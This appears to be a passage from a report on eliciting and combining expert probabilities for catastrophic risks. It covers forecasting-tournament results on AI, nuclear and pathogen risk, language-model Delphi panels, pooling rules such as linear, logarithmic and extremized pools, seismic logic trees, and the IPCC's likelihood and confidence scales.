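The expert columns mix several panels. About 30 AI experts assessed AI, 13 nuclear experts assessed nuclear weapons, and only seven biological experts answered the final questions on pathogens. The 1% for engineered pathogens is therefore the median of seven answers. The organisers also kept questions about the worst pathogen risks out of the team discussions, for fear of spreading dangerous ideas, so no one had to defend their estimates to the team.

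Specialists may also rate their own subject as more dangerous than other people do. Experts from other fields put the probability of nuclear extinction at 0.19%, about a third of the nuclear experts' figure. However, people who study existential risk in general put it at 0.7%, so specialising in nuclear weapons can't be the only reason for a high estimate.

The ranking of the risks depends on who is asked and whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, while the experts put AI first. Both groups put AI first for extinction. The superforecasters differ from Ord on the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk, although Hadshar suggests that they agree with him about the ratios between risks, if not the sizes. Ord's AI estimate is 100 times his nuclear estimate, while the superforecasters' AI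 estimate is only five times their nuclear one. Ord also thinks engineered pandemics are far more dangerous than nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters thought engineered pandemics were about seven times less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction.

Taking figures from different panels can produce inconsistent probabilities. In *Can humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace?*, a later study, 41 superforecasters gave a median probability of 1% to nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people by 2045. In the tournament, superforecasters gave 1.83% to nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. The extra five years can't plausibly explain why the far deadlier event has the higher probability. The panels answered at different times and may have had different members, so perhaps no forecaster contradicted themselves, but a planner who took one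 number from each study would be using inconsistent estimates.

### Why months of argument changed so little

The organisers hoped that experts and superforecasters would learn from each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months, neither group had changed the other's views much. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they don't expect the outcome to embarrass them soon. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

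The tournament's format probably didn't help. Participants argued through written comments, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. McCluskey thought the 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The institute later tried a better format, but the participants still barely converged. It brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate, the groups whose estimates of 0.1% and 25% Lohn uses to illustrate belief and plausibility. Each spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments well. The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the matter, but the best one they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

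The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. So a large part of their disagreement is about when the danger will come. A funder deciding what to do this decade needs to know that, but can't see it from the headline figures of 0.1% and 25%.

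Tournament participants who gave high risk estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons too. Some of them may think the world is more fragile than others do, and that belief is hard to change with arguments about AI.

### What the scored questions show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters were both far more accurate than the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

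The AI questions went badly for everyone, and worse for the superforecasters. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
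| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same surge in language models produced all four events, so they aren't independent. If we treat them as one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by perhaps 2:1 to 4:1. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65:1.

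The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, but there their optimism made them less accurate. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected faster technological progress in general.

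Astral Codex Ten noted that two other AI questions from the tournament already appeared to show the same pattern by 2023. The superforecasters' median estimate for the cost of training a leading AI model by 2024 was $35 million, but a leak suggested that GPT-4 had cost $63 million. The superforecasters expected an AI to pass a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, in 2060, and the experts expected it in 2045, but GPT-4 already seemed very close to passing.

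All this is a good reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will improve. It is a weaker reason to doubt their forecasts of extinction by 2100, because AI progress is only one step towards extinction. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster who answered raised their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the median AI expert raised theirs from 2% to 6%. With the same assumption about timing, the experts' estimate was still six times as high. The groups disagreed about what such an AI would do, which benchmark results can't settle.

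The institute also found that participants who did well on the 38 questions gave about the same long-run risks as those who did badly, so a planner can't use these scores to choose between 0.38% and 3%. Skill may still matter in long-run forecasting. The participants were similar in accuracy, and people could score well on many of the questions by expecting little to change, which is poor preparation for predicting something unprecedented.

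Waiting won't do much to show which group is right either. The median superforecaster put extinction through AI by 2030 at 0.0001% and the median AI expert at 0.02%, so both expected it not to happen. If humanity reaches 2100, an outcome to which the superforecasters gave 99.62% and the experts 97%, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts is slow and that good short-run substitutes are hard to find.

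### Language models as panellists

Human panels are slow and expensive, so SaferAI and others have tried language models instead. AI forecasters have come close to the accuracy of the best humans on questions about future events, as Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes. But risk models often need numbers that nobody will ever observe, such as the chance that a certain kind of attacker gets past a certain kind of defence.

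Lorenz and Fritz built expert panels by giving one language model five roles, such as a malware specialist and a former intelligence analyst, and supplying each with the same evidence. In the full procedure, each panellist gives an estimate with reasons, another copy of the model summarises the answers anonymously, and the panellists revise their estimates.

The researchers first tested the panels on known results from three published benchmarks, which measure how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. The panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. When the researchers also hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels did little better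 than chance, so their estimates had relied on knowledge of the agents and not just patterns in the numbers.

These are good results, but they come from a single round of answers, so they don't show that the Delphi discussion helps. The panellists were also overconfident, as their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

The researchers then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated how likely criminals were to succeed in writing malware with help from AI systems of different abilities. The two panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel was within 5 points of one human panel, so it must have been at least 11.6 points from the other. When human panels disagree this much, agreement with one of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

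Agreement was worst for distant dates and open-ended quantities. Both models' median estimates of the rise in sea level from melting ice by 2050 under high warming were about 65 millimetres, while the human experts' median was 120 millimetres.

Five roles played by one model also don't count as five independent experts. In a study of ransomware, changing the role moved the first estimates by 2.4 points on average, while changing the model moved them by 4.8. After discussion, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Someone who saw only the final answers from one model would think the panel was nearly unanimous. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round answers and by how much different models disagree.

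None of the accuracy tests involved rare events. An average error of five percentage points is tolerable for a success rate of 40%, but it is fifty times the size of a 0.1% risk. Planners have no evidence yet that a panel of models can distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

For now, the models may be most useful for finding faults in the questions. In the ransomware study, the briefing gave the share of victims who pay as 30% and their average payment as $550,000. The panellists had to estimate how much AI would raise the ransom, meaning the amount from victims who pay. Most of them multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, the average across all victims. The researchers found the mistake by reading the panellists' reasoning. They reworded the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. If they had found such an ambiguity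 after a four-month Delphi study, they would have had to reconvene the panel.

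## Pooling several estimates of one risk

Suppose five specialists estimate the probability of the same disaster over the same period and, after discussing it, still give 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 30%. A risk portfolio usually has room for one figure per row, so the planner has to pool the five estimates. Depending on the method, she can get 2% or 8.5%.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

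The linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. If the experts give probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the planner gives them weights w₁ to wₙ that sum to 1, the pooled probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With equal weights, the five answers give 42.6%/5, or 8.5%.

The logarithmic pool averages odds instead. The odds of an event are o = p/(1 − p), so a 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The planner raises each expert's odds to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results, and turns the answer back into a probability:

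o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ, and p = o/(1 + o)

With equal weights, this is the geometric mean of the odds. The five experts' odds are 0.001, 0.005, 0.020, 0.111 and 0.429. Their geometric mean is 0.0218, which corresponds to a probability of 2.1%. If a question has more than two outcomes, the planner takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

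The simplest alternative is the median, or middle answer, which is 2%. It is close to the logarithmic pool here, but the two respond differently when an expert changes her mind or leaves:

| Change to the panel | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 2.1% | 2% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 8.5% | 0.9% | 2% |
| Highest answer rises from 30% to 60% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 2% |
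| Expert who said 0.1% leaves | 10.6% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Expert who said 30% leaves | 3.2% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The expert who said 30% accounts for 70% of the linear pool, so a planner who uses that pool should examine the reasons behind the highest answers most closely. With the logarithmic pool, she has to examine the reasons behind the lowest answers just as closely, because if one expert says the disaster is impossible, the pool is zero, whatever the other four think.

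### Merging categories and learning something new

Each pool has a useful property that the other lacks. Suppose two experts each assign probabilities to three outcomes for a city's water supply this decade: a cyber attack cuts it off first, an accident does, or neither does.

| | Cyber attack | Accident | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Expert 2 | 40% | 1% | 59% |
| Linear pool | 25% | 5.5% | 69.5% |
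| Logarithmic pool | 21.8% | 3.4% | 74.8% |

A hospital only needs to know whether the water will be cut off. Adding the pooled figures in the first two columns gives 30.5% for the linear pool and 25.2% for the logarithmic pool. The planner could instead add each expert's own figures first, which gives 20% and 41%, and then pool the totals. The linear pool is still 30.5%, but the logarithmic pool is 29.4%.

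The logarithmic answer changes because, for a given arithmetic mean, the geometric mean falls as the numbers differ more, and these experts disagree more about the causes than about the total. Splitting a category in two can therefore lower its logarithmic pool but never raise it, as long as the other categories stay the same.

The logarithmic pool does better when new evidence arrives. Suppose two other experts give a disaster probabilities of 10% and 50%, and then both see evidence that is nine times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule for revising probabilities, each expert multiplies her odds by nine, which raises the two probabilities to 50% and 90%.

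- The logarithmic pool was 25% before the news. Multiplying its odds by nine gives 75%, and pooling the experts' revised answers also gives 75%.
- The linear pool was 30% before the news. Multiplying its odds by nine gives 79%, but pooling the revised answers gives 70%.

With the linear pool, the pooled probability can depend on whether an official announces new information before or after the experts report. Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that someone could manipulate the result by choosing when to disclose the information.

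No sensible rule has both properties. Suppose merging categories never changes an event's pooled probability. The planner can then merge everything except the event she cares about into "not this event", so the pooled probability can depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Call the rule D, and let x and y be the experts' lists of probabilities for two events that can't both happen. The pooled probability that one of them happens must be the sum of their pooled probabilities, so D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y). Only weighted sums do this without ever giving a negative probability. If the pool is to be 10% whenever every expert says 10%, the weights must sum to 1, so the rule is the linear pool. With three or more outcomes, the weights must also be the same for every event, so the planner can't give a hacker more weight on cyber attacks and an engineer more weight on pipes.

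But the linear pool passes the updating test only if one expert has all the weight, so the only way to have both properties is to pick one expert and ignore the rest.

Some people think that one or other of these properties is not worth having. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) argues that a pooling rule wastes information if it uses only the experts' probabilities for the event in question. In its example, a man asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial idea seriously, the man learns something about how far to trust that professor on where Nixon lives. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts a broader objection by the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley, who held that a pooled probability is nobody's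 belief, so there is no reason to expect it to behave as one person's beliefs should.

The linear pool's trouble with new evidence also has a fairly natural fix, which is to give more weight to the expert who predicted the evidence better. Suppose the evidence had a 90% chance of appearing if the disaster was coming and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The expert who put the disaster at 10% would have given the evidence an 18% chance of appearing, and the one who put it at 50% would have given it a 50% chance. If the planner changes the weights from 50:50 to 18:50, the linear pool of the experts' revised answers is 79%, the same as she would get by updating the original pool directly. The two results conflict only if she keeps the weights fixed.

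### Portfolios that somebody will add up

In a portfolio, being able to merge categories usually matters more than being able to update in any order, because someone will eventually want a total. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows what can go wrong, using an example in which exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. When the three methods are applied to each event separately, the linear pool gives each event 33.3%, for a total of 100%; the logarithmic pool gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%; and the median gives each 25%, for a total of 75%. A planner who added up the medians would wrongly conclude that there was a 25% chance of none of the events happening.

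The same thing happens with the city's water. A planner who applies the logarithmic pool to each row separately gets 21.4% for a cyber attack and 3.2% for an accident, or 24.6% together. If she applies it to the experts' totals, she gets 29.4%. A minister who sees both totals will reasonably ask why they differ by 4.8 points.

She could rescale the rows to make them add up, but the probability of a cyber attack would then depend on whether anyone had asked about accidents. Splitting a category also lowers its logarithmic pool, so a danger that fills three rows would tend to look smaller than an equal danger that fills one. People who judge the parts of a category separately tend to overestimate the total, but the two errors may not cancel out.

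The linear pool is therefore the better default for a portfolio whose probabilities will be added up. The figures from the 2022 tournament on existential risk are medians, so there is no reason to expect those for separate causes to sum to the figure for the overall risk from any cause.

Even with the linear pool, it is safer to calculate each expert's result separately and then pool the results. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a flood at 1% and another at 10%, and each is sure of her figure. Pooling gives 5.5%, which becomes 68% over twenty years if the planner treats it as a constant yearly risk. But the experts' twenty-year figures are 18% and 88%, which average 53%. The 68% is too high for the same reason as in the example of the valley that either floods often or can't flood at all.

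Two risks that every expert considers independent may not be independent once the experts' probabilities are pooled. Suppose one expert gives each of two disasters a 10% chance, another gives each a 50% chance, and both think the disasters are independent. An equally weighted linear pool gives each disaster a 30% chance. Treating them as independent then gives a 51% chance of at least one, but the experts' own probabilities of at least one are 19% and 75%, which average 47%. The results differ because the disasters are dependent under the pool. If one happens, the expert who gave the higher probabilities was probably right about the other too.

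### Different evidence or the same evidence

Both pools give a probability between the lowest estimate and the highest. That can be wrong when the experts have different evidence. If several experts each have their own evidence for a disaster and each says 90%, someone who had seen all the evidence could be more confident than any of them.

Suppose two experts both say 25%. What the planner should conclude depends on where they started and whether they saw the same evidence:

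| What the experts had to go on | Best combined estimate |
|---|---|
| The same evidence | 25% |
| Separate evidence, starting from 10% | 50% |
| Separate evidence, starting from 50% | 10% |

In the middle row, each expert's evidence tripled the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. Two independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds by nine, to 1:1. In the bottom row, each expert's evidence cut the odds to a third, from 1:1 to 1:3, so together they cut them to 1:9. If o₀ is the starting odds that all the experts share, the general formula is

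o = o₀ × (o₁/o₀) × (o₂/o₀) × … × (oₙ/o₀)

Dietrich and List call this multiplicative pooling. They recommend it when each expert's evidence is private, and the logarithmic pool when the experts have the same evidence but interpret it differently. They think the linear pool can be defended as a fair way to represent a group, but not as the best use of what the group knows.

Most panels fall between the two extremes. Forecasters therefore often use a compromise called extremizing. They average the estimates and then move the result further from the starting point:

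o = o₀ × (pooled odds/o₀)^k, with k greater than 1

*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) cites evidence that making an average probability more extreme improves forecasts of international events, but calls the usual techniques ad hoc. Many of them move the average away from 50%, whatever the question. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue for moving it away from the base rate instead. In Phoenix, where it rains on about one day in ten, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%.

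For rare disasters, the starting point can determine whether the adjustment raises or lowers the estimate. With k at 1.5, moving the five experts' logarithmic pool of 2.1% away from 50% lowers it to 0.3%, but moving it away from a base rate of 0.1% raises it to 9%. For a danger with no accepted base rate, such as an AI catastrophe, the planner doesn't know which way to move the estimate or how far.

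She also needs to know how much evidence the experts share, and she can't learn this from their answers alone. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, show that extremizing an average, or moving it further from a known starting point, can improve it a lot. But the best amount of extremizing ranges from a great deal, if the experts' evidence is independent, to none, if it is identical. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that when experts share information that the decision-maker lacks, the best estimate can lie closer to the base rate than the average does. People who estimate AI risk have mostly read the same papers and each other's forecasts, so there is little case for extremizing their average.

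### Treating opinions as data

A Bayesian planner can avoid choosing a pooling formula by treating each expert's estimate as evidence. Lichtendahl and colleagues quote the decision analyst Peter Morris, who wrote in 1974 that "to the decision maker, the probability assessment is information". The planner starts with her own probability of the disaster, then asks how likely the experts would be to give their estimates if the disaster were coming and if it weren't.

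Suppose the planner's own estimate is 1%, and a career specialist in the danger gives it a high probability. The planner thinks such a specialist would give a high probability 60% of the time if the disaster were coming and 20% of the time if it weren't, since people tend to specialise in dangers that already worry them. The specialist's answer therefore triples the planner's odds and raises her estimate to 2.9%. A colleague of the specialist then gives a high probability too. Given what the specialist said, the planner thinks the colleague had a 90% chance of doing this if the disaster were coming and a 75% chance if it weren't. The colleague's answer therefore multiplies her odds by only 1.2 and raises her estimate to 3.5%.

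Unlike the pools, this method accounts for experts who chose the subject because they were already worried and experts who copy each other. But the planner has to supply all those percentages herself. Dietrich and List doubt that anyone could find a model rich enough to do this properly, or that a group could agree on one. For AI extinction, nobody has observed how experts talk in the years before it happens, so the 60% would be another guess. The method is still a useful check against counting ten members of one research community as ten independent sources.

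### What the tests of pooling rules show

Researchers have tested pooling rules mainly on questions whose answers they could look up. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used thousands of resolved questions about real events, together with the probabilities that 70 AI forecasters had given. They formed 1,121 pairs of forecasters, leaving out the best forecaster in each group, and checked how often each pool beat or equalled both members of a pair:

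| Pooling rule | Pairs in which the pool did at least as well as both members |
|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 66% |
| Logarithmic, equal weights | 61% |
| Linear, weights fitted to past questions | 96% |
| Log-odds, weights fitted to past questions | 91% |

Fitting the weights mattered far more than choosing between probabilities and odds. The fitted weights didn't have to sum to 1, so some of the gain may come from correcting forecasters whose estimates were generally too high or too low. Fitting the weights also required hundreds of questions that both forecasters had already answered.

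Different simple rules did better in other tests. The median generally beat the mean in the forecasting tournament that *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) examines, because it is less sensitive to outliers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an AI forecaster that answered each question five times. Averaging the log odds worked best in practice, although the paper's mathematical argument supports averaging the probabilities.

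It is harder to tell whether unequal weights help when there are few past questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*) reviewed 49 studies that used Cooke's method, which tests experts on questions with known answers. They set the weights using about 80% of the test questions and checked them on the rest. Weighting experts by their test performance beat weighting them equally in 42 of the 49 studies. If there were no real difference between the two, a result at least that lopsided would occur about twice in ten million tries.

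But the winning score combined calibration with the narrowness of the ranges, and performance weights did better only on narrowness. Equal weights were slightly better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study of foodborne disease, found the same trade-off. A planner who cares most about avoiding ranges that miss the true value might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give.

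Weights can also fit the test questions too closely. In simulations with eight experts and twenty test questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that simple performance weights clearly beat equal weights on new questions. Weights optimised for the best score on the test questions gained little or nothing, because one or two experts received almost all the weight. *Forecasting continued increase in primary and secondary syphilis in the United States* used equal weights for a similar reason. With only five years of results available, errors in estimating the weights were expected to outweigh any benefit.

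Panels that mix models with people are no easier to weight. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) pooled computer models and human judgment to predict disease cases and deaths in the United States. For deaths, performance weights helped the models and hurt the humans when the researchers filled in missing forecasts one way, but did the opposite when they used another method.

Even without any track record to go on, a planner whose experts give ranges should pool their whole probability distributions rather than average the ends of the ranges. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a number lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. In a real example from Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their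 middle estimates was 533, but the middle of their pooled distribution was close to the true answer, 200.

None of this shows which pool is best for rare catastrophes. Suppose a planner had a hundred independent risks, each with the same five estimates as the one above. She should expect eight or nine disasters if the linear pool were right and about two if the logarithmic pool were right, so counting the disasters would distinguish the pools fairly well. But nobody has a hundred comparable AI risks to observe, and the pooling rules that do best on elections and share prices may work because of habits that forecasters have only on such questions.

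### Updating a judgment on a record

When a planner has both an expert's estimate and a historical record of the same danger, averaging the two ignores how long the record is. Suppose a geologist compares a volcano with similar ones elsewhere and expects one eruption every 100 years. A historian then finds town chronicles covering 500 years with no eruption recorded. Averaging the geologist's annual probability of 1 in 100 with the record's zero gives 1 in 200, and it would give the same answer if the chronicles covered only five years.

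A better method is to treat the geologist's opinion as a short record. Suppose it counts as one eruption in 100 years of observation. Adding the 500 quiet years gives one eruption in 600 years, so the new estimate is about 1 in 600 a year.

The mathematics behind this is the gamma–Poisson model, which Lichtendahl and colleagues also use. Let r be the unknown yearly rate. If the geologist's opinion is worth a events in b years, her belief in each value of r is proportional to r^(a−1) × e^(−br). The chance of seeing k events in T years is proportional to r^k × e^(−rT). By Bayes' rule, her new belief is proportional to the product of the two:

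r^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+T)r)

This has the same form as before, with a + k events in b + T years, so its average rate is (a + k)/(b + T). Here the rate is (1 + 0)/(100 + 500), or 1/600. If the chronicles had recorded two eruptions, the rate would be 3/600, or 1/200.

The estimate depends heavily on how much the opinion is worth, and the 1% alone doesn't tell us that:

| What the geologist's 1% is worth | Estimate after 500 quiet years |
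|---|---|
| 0.1 eruptions in 10 years | 1 in 5,100 |
| 1 eruption in 100 years | 1 in 600 |
| 10 eruptions in 1,000 years | 1 in 150 |

This is Keynes's weight of evidence expressed in years. The planner can find it by asking the geologist how many quiet years would halve her estimate. In the table, the answers would be 10, 100 and 1,000. The planner should ask before the geologist reads the chronicles, because otherwise the quiet years will count twice.

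A record of past outcomes can also help to settle a disagreement. Suppose the five experts' figures were yearly risks, and ten years then passed without the disaster. The expert who said 0.1% had given this outcome a 99% chance, while the one who said 30% had given it less than 3%. Reweighting the experts by the probability each gave this outcome reduces the 30% expert's weight from a fifth to less than a hundredth, and cuts the linear pool from 8.5% to 2.1%.

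The formula works only for years in which the disaster could have happened. If the volcano's vent was blocked for most of the 500 years and has since reopened, the planner might count the record as only 50 years, which gives 1 in 150. Nobody has had a superintelligent AI, so the fact that nobody has lost control of one counts as zero years of record. When T is zero, the formula gives a/b, which is the expert's original estimate with no added evidence, even if it is called "Bayesian" or "updated on the historical record".

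### Earthquake logic trees and the choice between mean and median

Engineers who assess earthquake risk have argued for years about how to combine rival estimates. They often have several plausible models of a fault and several of how the ground shakes, but too little data to choose between them. They put the models in a logic tree, where each branch is one combination of models, weighted by how strongly the experts believe it.

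Suppose engineers want to estimate the yearly chance of ground shaking strong enough to wreck a nuclear plant. They give 60% weight to the fault being slow and 40% to it being active. They also give 70% weight to a model with weak shaking and 30% to one with strong shaking.

| Branch | Weight | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Slow fault, weak shaking | 42% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Slow fault, strong shaking | 18% | 1 in 10,000 |
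| Active fault, weak shaking | 28% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Active fault, strong shaking | 12% | 1 in 1,000 |

The mean, which is the linear pool of the branches, is about 1 in 5,900, and the median is 1 in 10,000. A regulator who allows a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 would accept the site on the median and reject it on the mean. About 70% of the mean comes from the bottom branch, which the engineers think has a 12% chance of being right.

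In 2005 the earthquake hazard specialists Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer objected to relying on the mean because a few extreme branches can control it at very low probabilities. Experts may have given those branches some weight merely to be on the safe side. Abrahamson and Bommer preferred to choose a percentile openly, which could be the median or a more cautious one. Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro defended the mean the same year because decisions based on expected losses require it.

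The defenders are right if the weights are probabilities the assessor actually believes, for the same reason as with the sixteen sealed machines. The median would be the same even if the bottom branch's estimate were 1 in 10. But the critics are right that the weights need checking. An engineer who gives the bottom branch 12% out of politeness, when she really believes 2%, more than doubles the mean.

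The same problem is starker in panels on AI risk. The sceptical and worried groups who debated each other for the Forecasting Research Institute began with median estimates of 0.1% and 25%, and ended at about 0.12% and 20%. The linear pool of the final figures is about 10%, and the logarithmic pool is 1.7%. Dietrich and List's argument seems to support 1.7%, since the groups had shared their evidence at length. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a reason to prefer 10%: if you think one of several experts is about right but don't know which, your own probability is the average of theirs.

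The two groups' estimates look more like two rival views of the world than two noisy readings of the same one, because they were still far apart at the end, but this is a matter of judgment. A funder who gives each view a 50% chance of being right should use 10% when she calculates expected losses. Nearly all of that figure comes from the 50% chance she gave the worried group. If she thinks that group has only a 10% chance of being right, the pooled risk falls to 2.1%, so she should put more effort into estimating that chance than into choosing a pooling formula.

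## Stating probability and confidence as the IPCC does

A funder who pools two rival views of AI can get a risk of 10%. In a table, that figure looks the same as a 10% chance of flooding estimated from a century of records. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) avoids this ambiguity by grading "likelihood", which is how probable an outcome is, separately from "confidence", which is how good the evidence is and how well it agrees.

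The four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules. IPCC authors followed them in the Sixth Assessment, and the rules still apply now that work on the Seventh has begun. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for a February 2026 IPCC workshop, cites the note as the basis for confidence statements. One aim of the workshop was to recommend how systematic reviews of research could strengthen the way authors assess uncertainty.

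### Evidence, agreement and confidence

IPCC authors first judge the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then judge the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both judgements to choose a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. There is no formula for this choice, so two teams could give different levels to a finding with "medium evidence, high agreement", although more evidence or more agreement should generally mean more confidence. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those two judgements and give no confidence level.

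Confidence is different from probability. For example, you can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Low confidence in a finding means, as the IPCC explains in the Sixth Assessment, that the finding is the best conclusion available from what scientists currently know. It does not mean high confidence in the opposite finding.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each author write down a private assessment before the discussion starts, as in a Delphi panel.

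### The likelihood scale and when authors may use it

The likelihood scale has seven main terms, and authors may add three more, marked here with an asterisk:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
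| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's likelihood terms overlap. An outcome with a probability of 99.5% is likely, very likely and virtually certain, so a reader can't rank two outcomes that are both described as "likely".

The IPCC's likelihood terms also suit climate findings better than rare disasters. Ord's 1 in 10 for AI counts as "very unlikely". His figures for nuclear war and stellar explosions both count as "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is a million times the second. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range or a full probability distribution where authors have enough information, and numbers matter even more in a risk portfolio than in a climate report.

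IPCC authors must not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. Alexander would give 50% to each of the two unlabelled bins in his mystery process, whereas an IPCC author would say only that the evidence was limited.

How much authors may say depends on how much they know:

| What the authors can establish | What they report |
|---|---|
| Very little, because nobody understands or can measure the processes well | Evidence and agreement only |
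| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
| An order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| A probability for an event or outcome | A likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, for which confidence should be high or very high |

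When the IPCC states a likelihood without a confidence level, readers can infer that its confidence is at least high. In practice, the IPCC also publishes some likelihoods in which it has only medium confidence, and labels them as such.

The IPCC has for years used one scale for likelihoods, whether they come from statistics on past observations, from models or from asking experts. Readers can't tell the source from the word "unlikely", so authors must also write what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a traceable account, which describes the evidence, the assumptions and how they combined them. Risk portfolios would benefit from the same practice. A short note on each row about where its probability came from would have spared readers much of the confusion over the several figures that people call "the asteroid risk".

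### One finding from start to finish

In 2013 the IPCC reported that greenhouse gases had likely warmed the Earth's surface by between 0.5°C and 1.3°C from 1951 to 2010. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) traces how the IPCC arrived at this finding.

They relied on two studies that compared the temperature record with climate models. In simplified form, both studies fitted the equation

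T = β₁G + β₂H + β₃N + v

T is the observed change in temperature. G, H and N are the changes that models predict from greenhouse gases, other human influences and natural causes. The βs are the factors by which each prediction must be scaled to match the record, and v is the climate's own variability.

1. Each study gave a range for the warming due to greenhouse gases, running from the 5th to the 95th percentile.
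2. The IPCC authors took the narrowest range, to one decimal place, that covered both: 0.5°C to 1.3°C.
3. A 90% range would normally earn the term "very likely".
4. But G, H and N are themselves uncertain, and the two studies allowed for this in different and imperfect ways. The authors therefore lowered the likelihood to "likely".
5. They stated no confidence level, which implies that it was high or very high.

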